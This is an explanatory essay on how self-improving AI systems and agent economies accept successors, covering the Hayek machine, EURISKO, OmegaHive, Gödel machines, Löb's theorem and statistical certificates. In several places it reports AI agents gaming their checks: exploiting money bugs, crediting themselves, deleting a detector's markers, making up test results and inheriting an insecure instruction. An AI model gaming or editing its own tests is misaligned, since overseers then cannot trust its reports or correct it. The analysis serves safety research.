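In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built a market of AI programs called the Hayek machine. He named it after Friedrich Hayek, an economist who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central authority could collect. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes tests of an early version on stacking puzzles, with rewards for partial progress. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version that could learn some puzzles from a single reward at the end.

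Each agent is a small program with some money, and the first agents are random code. In every auction, each agent simulates what it would do next and estimates how much the resulting position is worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and becomes the puzzle's owner. Only the owner can make moves, collect a reward for solving the puzzle, or sell it in the next auction.

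Baum and Durdanovic give an example from Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars back and forth on a crowded grid to let a marked car out. Four agents solved one puzzle in five auctions and earned a reward of 13. The first winner had no previous owner to pay, so its bid left the economy.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
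| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 (from itself) | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 (to itself) | 13 (reward) | −0.853 |

A1006 gained the most, although it never collected a reward, because it moved the cars into a position for which the next agent paid much more. A1198 slightly overestimated the reward and lost 0.741 on this puzzle, but it made money on others. Together the agents gained 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the first bid.

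An agent with enough money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting money and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. The system removes agents whose money falls below the amount they started with. It also charges a tiny tax on computing time, so slow agents have to earn more to survive.

### What the economy solved

The main test was Blocks World, in which the agents have to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, with only two spare stacks. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a function that counts the blocks already in the right place.

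| Problem | Hayek machine | Other learning methods they tried |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World with the counter | almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run | up to about 8 blocks |
| Blocks World without the counter | about 50 blocks | about 4 blocks |
| Rubik's cube | about half the cube | no useful progress |
| Rush Hour, 40 puzzles | 15 solved in one run or another, at most 9 at once | none of the full puzzles |

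In Blocks World, the economy developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. A few agents, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, took wrong blocks off the copy. About 1,000 stackers each tried a different way of adding the right ones, and closers declared the copy finished. Hundreds of agents could act in turn before any reward arrived.

But a person can easily write a program that solves Blocks World, and each economy learned only one kind of puzzle. Progress on Rubik's cube stopped after a few days because the next useful piece of code was too long to find by mutation.

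Baum and Durdanovic also tried agents that wrote other agents. These creators received a share of the profits of the agents they made, and of those agents' own creations, so the economy rewarded them for their descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. After a week, the economy did 30% to 50% better than one that replaced the creators' work with random mutations. But the creators used so much computing time that the economy did no better than the simpler version without them.

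### How parasites get paid

The Hayek machine depends on two rules. Everything has an owner, and money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. If all the existing agents refuse trades that lose them money, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the reward for the whole economy. In practice, agents do make bad trades, especially at the start, but those that keep making them go broke.

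Earlier systems lacked clear ownership. In John Holland's classifier systems, many rules could be active at once and share a reward, so a rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had made success less likely. Selection favoured these parasitic rules because they were profitable.

Baum and Durdanovic tested each rule by breaking it. In one set of runs, they chose the winner of each auction by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids. Normally, an owner that values a puzzle at 13 can keep it by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. In the lottery, a rival that bids 2 against the owner's 13 takes the puzzle two times in 15. Economies with this lottery never solved more than six blocks, even with the counter, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

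Breaking the conservation of money did just as much damage. If a buyer pays 9 but the seller receives 10, two agents can sell the same puzzle back and forth and get richer without making a move. More than once, a bug in the code let agents create money, and each time they learned to exploit it and stopped solving puzzles. When too much money leaked out through taxes, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

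EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, had a different kind of parasite. The program used rules of thumb to discover concepts and new rules. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how it stored each concept or rule with its creator's name and a number for its worth. At first the creator was always Lenat, but the journalist George Johnson reports that as EURISKO designed fleets for a war game, more and more entries named the rule that had produced the concept. One rule became highly rated by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

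In the Hayek machine, an agent gets paid only if another agent gives up its own money or the puzzle pays a reward. In EURISKO, the rules could edit the records that determined their worth, and could add a name to a record without giving anything up. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same weakness, which let an agent delete the markers that the machine's detector needed. Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control code in a form that the program could change, but its attempts at meaningful changes always produced bugs.

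In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler looked for the strategy each set of rules favours in the long run, one that others can't displace once it is common. They list "self-rewarding" for EURISKO and "productive and wary" for markets. They wanted computational markets in which theft and forgery are impossible, because software can enforce ownership far more strictly than a legal system can.

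They also simulated a population whose members trade repeatedly and can cheat each other. Cheats spread quickly among agents that always cooperate, but then run out of victims. Agents that cooperate until someone cheats them, and then retaliate, drive the cheats to extinction. A population can therefore sometimes control parasites without enforced property rights, but only if enough members notice the cheating.

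The Hayek machine works out which agents contributed to a reward, but not whether the reward was deserved. A solved puzzle clearly deserves one, but if a flawed test determined the reward, the same economy would efficiently breed agents that exploit the test. The code that records payments and rewards is also a single point of failure, however many agents there are.

### The Hayek machine with language models

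Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with agents based on language models. Every agent in an economy uses the same frozen model and has one instruction for recognising when to act, another for what to do, and a fixed bid. Rich agents produce slightly changed copies of themselves. All agents pay rent, and when one goes bankrupt, the system replaces it with a version meant to correct its mistakes. A newcomer bids just above its rivals the first time it is eligible, so it gets at least one trial.

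On a set of mathematics problems, an economy of agents that could write only short answers began at 15.9%. After training, it averaged 43.9% and reached 57.0% in its best run. A single agent with the same small Llama model and no such restriction scored 51.9%, but that is the officially reported score for the model, whereas the economy had practised on similar problems.

The economy did better on financial research, where each of its agents could use only one of four tools. It averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four. Teams also outperformed single agents on financial questions in experiments by Kim and colleagues, so this may be an easy case for dividing work.

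Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the economy. Without auctions, the average fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when rich agents had no offspring, and to 26.0% when the system stopped producing corrected versions of bankrupt agents. Creating and replacing agents therefore mattered much more than the auction. This roughly fits the evidence from the self-rewriting coding agents, which improve through variation and selection without any market.

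A market might still turn back into a single system if one member can do everything. To test this, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to all the financial tools. The generalist briefly multiplied but then shrank back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become a long list of procedures, whereas each specialist had learned precise rules for one tool. All the agents used the same underlying model, so a generalist with a stronger one might have done better.

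That model never changed, so the economy could improve the model's instructions but not its basic abilities. Bankruptcy can't remove a mistake that the model makes under every instruction, because all the participants share it.

### Goertzel's network without an owner

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, wants to connect AI systems owned by many different people. His organisation, SingularityNET, runs a marketplace where developers sell AI services. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel describes SingularityNET's platform as a way to run Hyperon, his AGI design, across computers around the world with no central owner. Hyperon combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which all work on one shared store of knowledge.

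A marketplace of services creates a weaker incentive to produce general intelligence than the Hayek machine creates to solve its puzzles. In the Hayek machine, all the money ultimately comes from solving the whole problem, but a customer in a marketplace pays for a service such as translation whether or not it fits into a larger mind. The market could therefore produce many good narrow services without combining them into an AGI.

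Goertzel claims that decentralisation rules out certain failures while allowing others, not that it is automatically safe. A network without an owner has no headquarters that can fail or come under the wrong control, but its computers can still share a flaw if they all run the same software.

### OmegaHive adds one mechanism at a time

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), Goertzel proposes a more direct route. He had met many people at an AGI conference who were asking groups of AI agents to turn a pile of research papers into an AGI all at once. He thinks this will fail because every component needs adjusting before it works at scale, and adjusting dozens of them together is intractable.

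His alternative starts with a *hive*, a group of agents that combine language models with Hyperon's long-term memory and reasoning. The OmegaHive project tests the hive on many abilities to get a baseline. The agents then choose one new mechanism from the research literature, such as a way of controlling attention, and build it into a copy of the hive. They compare the copy with the original under the same conditions, tune the mechanism and test again. They then add the mechanism to the main hive, set it aside for later or reject it, and the cycle starts again.

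A new mechanism can first run alongside the one it might replace, without controlling what the hive does. This is a stricter acceptance test than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which required only that a new agent could still edit code. Goertzel wants the hive's weakest abilities to count at least as much as its average, so that a large gain in coding can't hide a loss of memory.

The tests would also assign credit by removing a mechanism and measuring what changes. A rule like EURISKO's parasite would get no credit, since the discoveries would continue without it. But this requires many more tests when mechanisms affect one another. Testing every combination of three mechanisms takes eight versions of the hive, and 20 mechanisms would take more than a million.

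### Many hives, and the problem of the missing part

Different teams would run *forks*, separate versions of the hive that add mechanisms in different orders. Before building something, a hive would search the other forks for useful parts and test those too. Goertzel also plans a "metahive", in which perhaps a hundred hives constantly exchange advice and lessons without a central controller.

Each hive on its own is close to a single line of development in which changes must pass an acceptance test and can be undone. The forks add competition between designs, because a good part can spread to other forks and a bad design needn't make them all fail. But borrowing parts and relying on the same tests make the forks less independent.

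Testing mechanisms one at a time could reject something essential if general intelligence appears only when all its parts are together. Twenty mechanisms might produce a large jump in ability that no 19 of them would. Goertzel accepts that such jumps may happen, but expects each good component to improve at least some measurements before the jump. Slow, careful reasoning, for example, should help with hard problems straight away, even if it makes the hive worse at tasks that need a fast reaction. The hive could then learn when to use it.

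His answer is plausible for reasoning, which is useful by itself. It is less convincing for a mechanism that only connects others the hive doesn't have yet. Parking helps because the agents can return to a mechanism after those around it have improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent came from a branch that had twice got worse, so keeping apparent failures can be useful. But the agents would still have to guess which parked mechanisms to retry, and when.

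### What exists and what could stall it

As of August 2026, Goertzel's team had working agents and was trying preliminary versions of the loop, but it did not yet have the tests the loop depends on. The plan calls for ten testing environments, including a maze, a software project, a virtual laboratory and a society of agents. The metahive was also still a plan, and ASI:Chain, a more advanced version of the decentralised platform, had not moved beyond an early development network. Goertzel reports no measured gains from the loop, so OmegaHive is so far a detailed hypothesis about how cooperation could produce an AGI.

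He says so himself and lists ways the loop could stall. AI-written code may stay too brittle, or the mechanisms may fail to strengthen one another. Testing may be too expensive or too easy to game, and people may have to step in so often that the hive saves little work.

Goertzel wants the hives to build many of the tests themselves, which increases the danger of gaming because a mechanism and its test may share a blind spot. He proposes to create new test problems after the hive's code is frozen, and to run deliberately bad agents through each test to check that they score badly. One such agent would send ten times as many messages as a normal hive to produce the same result. These checks would catch the kinds of cheating that someone thought to include.

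### A centre, a market and three kinds of self-improvement

The Hayek machine coordinates its members through prices, and the metahive would do it through conversation. A central planner could also coordinate them, but Qi and colleagues object that it becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows and is a single point of failure. Genewein and colleagues think central control is more promising for AIs than human experience would suggest. Large human organisations need many layers of management partly because people can exchange only so much information. AIs could communicate much faster, so an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly. That would ease the bottleneck, but every member would still depend on the planner's judgement.

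Either arrangement could improve itself in three ways, which Genewein and colleagues name by analogy with human history. *Genetic* self-improvement means better code and hardware designs, *memetic* means reusable data and tools, and *cooperative* means specialisation that supports further growth. Einstein, for example, relied on earlier physics (memetic) and on other people to grow his food (cooperative).

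Human genes change slowly, so recent human progress came mostly from culture and cooperation. AIs can edit their own code quickly, so their equivalent of genetic change may be much more important for them. OmegaHive would change in this way whenever it adds a mechanism, and would use memetic, or cultural, change when hives share what they have learned.

The cooperative route requires savings that compound. If specialisation makes each task 10% cheaper and a collective spends the savings on more members, it can do about 11% more work on the same budget. If every round of growth made another 10% saving possible, the collective would do about 2.9 times as much work after ten rounds. Adding copies of the same agent also increases output, but the cost rises with the number of copies, and communication between them may use up part of the gain.

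The specialists in today's AI collectives are often one general model with different instructions, which is why Genewein and colleagues attribute many of the gains to parallel work. *Economy of Minds* fits that description, even though its specialists outcompeted a generalist. The Hayek machine's cleaners and stackers were more specialised because each had evolved its own code. Successful agents' profits paid for new agents but not for extra computing power, so even the Hayek machine lacked the reinvestment that would let a collective keep growing.

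## Proving that a successor will work: the Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

Almost every system described so far accepts a new version because it did well in games, tests or trades. Such evidence always leaves some chance of error, and over a single long line of successors even tiny chances add up. Proofs could avoid this. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, everything proved from them is true, however long the proof.

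### A program that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary learning method for acting in the world and a component that searches for proofs. Its programmer supplies axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the cost of each action. A utility function defines the goal, such as maximizing the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime.

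The machine then repeats three steps:

1. The searcher runs a short program that writes a candidate rewrite and a proof. The only instructions that can extend the proof add an axiom, apply a valid rule of inference or record something the machine has observed about its own state.
2. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a *target theorem*. This is a statement that switching to the rewrite at a particular time t gives higher expected utility than continuing to run the present program.
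3. If it does, and t has not yet passed, the rewrite takes control and may replace everything, including the searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

A rewrite that improves the program can still be a mistake if it prevents a better one later. Suppose a rewrite would add 10 units of utility and rule out further changes, while continuing to search would add 15 on average. The target theorem is then false, because the expected utility of continuing to run the present program includes the gains from any rewrites the searcher might find later. More generally, Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative.

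The guarantee depends on the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. It doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the utility function differs from what the builders wanted, each rewrite may make the machine better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, but the guarantee also requires them to be *sound*, meaning that everything they prove is true. A consistent system can still prove false statements, for example if an axiom describes the hardware wrongly.

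### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber thinks that if a small change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine may be able to show that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or not making it. He also imagines a world in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, but the machine's initial learning method spends a long time on preparation. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the preparation and press the lever.

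Proving that a new learning method will work better in the real world is much harder, because the answer depends on facts that nobody knows how to write down as axioms. Developers of language models found out that their methods worked by training the models and looking at the results, not by proving it from axioms.

The search can also be impractically slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries many proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time the right program needs, but the constant can be enormous. If the right program is 100 binary digits long and needs a million steps, the search could take about 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶, or roughly 10³⁶, steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years. The machine may eventually replace this searcher with a better one, but only after the original searcher has found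 the first proof.

Some improvements can't be proved useful. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and says that humans can't do much in such cases either. But people often adopt improvements without a proof, and so do the self-rewriting coding agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates.

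### What Rice's theorem rules out

An ideal acceptance test would correctly decide, for any program, whether it was a good successor. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can do this for any property of what programs compute, if some programs have the property and others don't.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever issue a command to delete its own backups. If one could, it could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. We would write a program that runs the calculation in isolation and then issues the command, so that it issues the command only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

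But Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. A program that prints "4" and stops will obviously never delete a backup. Engineers have proved important properties of much more complicated programs, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, by designing the code and the proof together.

A checker can also return "safe" only when it has a proof, and "don't know" otherwise. It will reject some good successors, but the parent only needs to find one that is good enough and that it can verify, so it doesn't have to classify every possible program.

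Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters only a finite number of events in its lifetime. In principle, someone could check them all, though this might take far too long.

### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises even if the parent designs its successor to be easy to verify. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

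Suppose a parent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will think faster or know more, so the parent can't work out in advance what it will do. The parent can only reason about the rule:

- The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
- If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
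- Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

A person who trusts T would accept the second line, but the parent has to prove it within T. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, makes this impossible in general. It states that for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. The parent can therefore prove the second line only for actions that T already proves safe. If T could prove such a line for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

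The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential statement. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let ψ be a statement that T proves equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a ψ exists.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves "if □ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent. T can verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well. It therefore proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if □ψ, then □φ".
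3. Now assume that T proves "if □φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if □ψ, then φ".
4. But that is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By step 1, it also proves φ.

The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. A faster proof searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds sooner are good. The machine will make those rewrites because it has proved target theorems in its own formal system, so expecting them to be good requires some reason to believe that what this system proves is true.

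An agent can face the same problem without rewriting itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study agents that are part of the environment they reason about, and so have to treat themselves as physical objects. Such an agent's future self is also a kind of successor, and the agent can't prove in T that it should trust whatever that future self proves.

### Three generations

A parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be a system of arithmetic with some axioms about the world. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms to the effect that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way.

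Suppose agent A reasons in T₂, its successor B in T₁, and B's successor C in T₀. A doesn't know what B will do, but it knows that B will take an action only if T₁ proves that the action is safe. Since T₂ includes the assumption that T₁ is sound, A can prove that B's actions will be safe, including any decision to build C. B can prove that building C is safe because T₁ includes the assumption that T₀ is sound.

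C can still do ordinary work, but it can't approve a successor that acts on whatever T₀ proves, including an exact copy of itself. It could approve one that reasons in a system weaker than T₀, or one so simple that C can foresee everything it will do.

A builder could make the chain longer by giving the first agent T₁₀₀ or even T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. The strength lost with each generation would probably have little effect on engineering or science, since it mostly concerns statements about the formal systems themselves. But the builder has to fix the maximum number of generations in advance, and no agent can approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite, is finite. A formal argument that AGIs need more than one parent relies on the same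 fact.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is for a parent to approve any successor that follows the same rule it does, without proving that the results will be good. This works if T is sound. But because the parent checks the successor's form and ignores its likely effects, it would reject a successor that reasoned in a different and better way, so later generations could never improve their own logic.

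Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle. One uses an endless sequence of formal systems, each strong enough to prove what a parent needs to know about the next. Such sequences exist, but they are artificial, and every successor still reasons in a weaker system than its parent.

In another approach, every agent has the same axioms, which refer to an unspecified number κ. One axiom means, roughly, that if κ is greater than zero, anything the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A parent can then approve a successor of exactly its own design, but the guarantee covers only an unspecified number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the underlying problem only partly solved.

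Giving an agent more trust in its successors can create the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no reason to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. This is called the *procrastination paradox*. A good theory has to let an agent trust its successor enough to build it, but not so much that every version leaves the work to the next.

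*Vingean reflection* is the broader problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors couldn't write realistic characters much more intelligent than themselves. But the agent may not need to predict each action. A spectator who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still be confident that it will beat a beginner.

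An AI might not need a proof that its successor will work, just as the spectator is confident without one. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists Vingean reflection alongside logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

A parent that is 99.99% confident that T is sound can act on that confidence despite Löb's theorem. The doubt doesn't grow if 100 generations all rely on T, because T is either sound for all of them or for none. If each generation instead used a different system with an independent 0.01% chance of being unsound, the chance that all 100 were sound would fall to about 99%. Since one fatal flaw can end a single line of successors, sharing one risk along that line is better than taking a new one with each replacement, although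 a flaw shared by parallel lines can end them all at once.

Making this precise is difficult. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system of probabilities can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within an arbitrarily small margin. But this result, called *probabilistic reflection*, only proves that such a system exists, and no computer can calculate all of its probabilities.

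*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each probability as a price in a market of trading programs, and sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the system learns to trust its own future probabilities. But this guarantee applies only in the limit, so the probabilities may be badly wrong when an AI has to choose a successor, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and trusting a successor's beliefs is easier than trusting its actions.

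In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study trust in actions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but say he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would approve such successors. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence. These early results are about idealised agents and are far from a method for approving a new neural network.

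### The claim that AGI can't be verified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI can be both truly general and certifiably safe. The argument begins with Rice's theorem, then considers whether limiting AI to finite computers would help. Exhaustive search can, in principle, check one fixed finite system. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety statement holds on every possible finite system. Even a single finite system may take impossibly long to search completely, as chess would.

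These results apply to a checker that has to handle every program, every finite computer or the worst possible case. A developer with one proposed successor and a known data centre has a much narrower task and can choose a design that is easier to check.

Gumbau Mezquita then turns to AI that modifies itself. If a fixed procedure for modifying programs makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

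The theorem is correct, but the paper's conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The modification removes every answer except the one for input 0, so the modified program is never safe. If we know the current program is safe, we know the modified one won't be. The theorem holds in this example only because it can be impossible to tell whether the current program is safe.

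A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 4 to question 0. If the program answers 0 to question 1, the modification procedure changes all its answers to 5. Otherwise, the procedure only adds 1 to its answer to question 2. This procedure meets all the theorem's conditions, including that it can make a safe program unsafe. But a program that starts by answering 4, 1 and 0 to questions 0, 1 and 2 will change at every step and always answer 4 to question 0.

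The theorem also doesn't apply if the system can make only modifications that are known to preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, but says that the restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The loss may be large, but we can't work out its size from the theorem.

Another result is more relevant to ordinary testing. Suppose a tester checks inputs 0 to 10 and the program fails on input 11. The next version fixes input 11, the tester adds it to the test, and the program now fails on input 12. This can continue forever, with every version passing the full test but still being unsafe. The result applies to testers who check only a limited number of outputs, whereas a proof about the code can cover every input.

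### What rivals and outside verifiers can do

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AGIs can't solve the problem by supervising each other, because a supervisor able to understand an AGI would be an AGI too and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This follows only if a checker must be as capable as the system it checks, but a small program can check a proof that it could never have found. An AGI could attach a proof to each modification it proposes, and a simple checker could reject any modification without a valid proof. However, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, the checker would also reject safe modifications whose proofs are too long.

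A fixed outside verifier could avoid the descending chain of systems. If it reasons in T₁, it can approve any number of successive AIs that reason in T₀, because no AI has to approve the next one. But each approval can cover only what the new AI does itself. If an approval also had to cover any AIs that the new AI might propose, the verifier would need to prove that its own later approvals would be sound, and Löb's theorem would apply again. People would have to trust T₁ for other reasons, and the verifier would be a single point of failure.

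The verifier would also check only the properties people had given it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated tests led a self-improving system to add an instruction to ignore invalid security certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further improvement on clean tests. A proof that each version could complete its tasks wouldn't have ruled this out. Pu and colleagues also warn that a change to the improvement process can invalidate earlier checks, so the AIs must not be able to edit the verifier.

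Rival AIs that reason in different systems can't get around Gödel's limit on self-verification by verifying each other in a circle. Suppose A can prove that B's system is sound, and B can prove that A's is sound. A can check B's proof and, having proved B's system sound, conclude that its own system is sound and therefore consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so A's system must be inconsistent. The same argument works for a circle of any size. A group that relies on such proofs must therefore accept at least one member's soundness without proof.

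Löb's theorem can nevertheless help rivals cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will. Then T can prove that if T proves both will cooperate, they will. By Löb's theorem, T proves that both will cooperate, and they do. A version of this result also holds for programs with limited time and memory. But the result concerns a single choice by programs whose code is open to inspection, so it gives neither program a reason to trust what the other might do or build later.

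A competing population can also do without proofs, by building several successors and keeping those that work. No parent has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the population needs some other way to tell which successors are bad.

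## Testing a successor when proof is out of reach

Without proofs, a single line of successors and a competing population both have to rely on tests. Each replacement adds to the risk of wrongly accepting a successor, so a longer line needs stricter tests.

### An error allowance for the whole chain

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing a successor without proof. A Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) requires only a *statistical certificate* instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. The certificate is a test result that a successor would be very unlikely to achieve if it were no better than its predecessor.

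The procedure separates proposing a change from confirming it. The system can try many versions on the same development tests while searching for a candidate. The best version's score may be partly luck, so the system freezes that version and the scoring rule, then compares the version with its predecessor on freshly drawn tests. Only these fresh tests count towards the certificate.

The whole chain has one error allowance, such as 5%, and every confirmation test uses up part of it, even if the candidate fails. Without this limit, a system might test 100 useless changes that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If each has only a 0.05% chance, the total risk is at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

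If nobody knows how long the chain will be, attempt k can get a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). That is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5%.

The candidates must not be able to edit the tests, the acceptance rule or the record of how much allowance remains, because one coding agent deleted its detector's markers and other agents made up test results.

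### How many tests a small gain needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to work out how many tests are needed. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

Suppose we know that the predecessor scores 60% in the long run, and we accept a successor if it averages at least 62% over n tests. A successor that is no better than the predecessor passes with probability at most e^(−2n × 0.02²). This bound is 5% when n is ln(20)/0.0008, or about 3,700. If we spread the 5% over 100 replacements, each is allowed 0.05% and needs ln(2,000)/0.0008, or about 9,500 tests.

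| Gain to confirm | Replacements sharing the 5% | Tests for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | about 3,700 |
| 2 points | 100 | about 9,500 |
| 2 points | 1,000,000 | about 21,000 |
| 1 point | 100 | about 38,000 |

A longer chain requires only slightly more tests for each replacement, but halving the gain quadruples the number of tests.

These figures cover only the risk of accepting a useless successor. About half the time, a successor that really is 2 points better will average less than 62% and we will reject it. With a lower pass mark and about 25,000 tests, we could accept it at least 95% of the time and still keep the risk of accepting a useless one at 0.05%. If we don't know the predecessor's true score, we have to test both versions on the same tasks, and the inequality then requires four times as many.

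Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for every possible pattern of scores. For pass-or-fail tests, a more exact calculation would roughly halve the 3,700. That is still far more than the 60 tasks often used in experiments with self-rewriting coding agents. By the same inequality, 60 tasks can confirm only gains of about 16 points or more at 5% risk, even when the predecessor's score is known exactly.

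A competing population needs more tests, mostly because it has more candidates. If ten rivals compete for each of the 100 places in the chain, each candidate gets a tenth of the allowance and needs about 12,400 tests instead of 9,500, so the total is about 13 times as large.

### Fewer mistakes, but also fewer improvements

Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. Each candidate used a different number of strips, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 chains of 40 rounds each.

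When the program accepted any candidate that looked better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of the chains adopted at least one harmful change. With an SGM, none did, and the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the SGM used about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% risk at every confirmation did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the SGM, so the benefit here came from confirming candidates on fresh tests, not from sharing a risk allowance across confirmations.

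In a simulation that mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes, the shared allowance reduced wrong acceptances. At least one occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of the SGM's chains, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the simpler rule. But almost all the wrong acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect, and it also missed more improvements. When the larger gains were easy to detect, the SGM accepted 5.0 improvements per chain, compared with 5.4 under the simpler rule. When they were harder to detect, it accepted 0.3, compared with 1.3.

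Wu and colleagues tested real training with an image classifier, allowing only two attempts to improve it. The first candidate scored 11.9 percentage points higher than its predecessor on 25,000 sampled images, so the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points during development but lost 0.02 points on fresh samples, so the system rejected it. Each check took about half a minute, while all the training took more than four hours. Checking an AI agent that spends hours on each task would take much longer.

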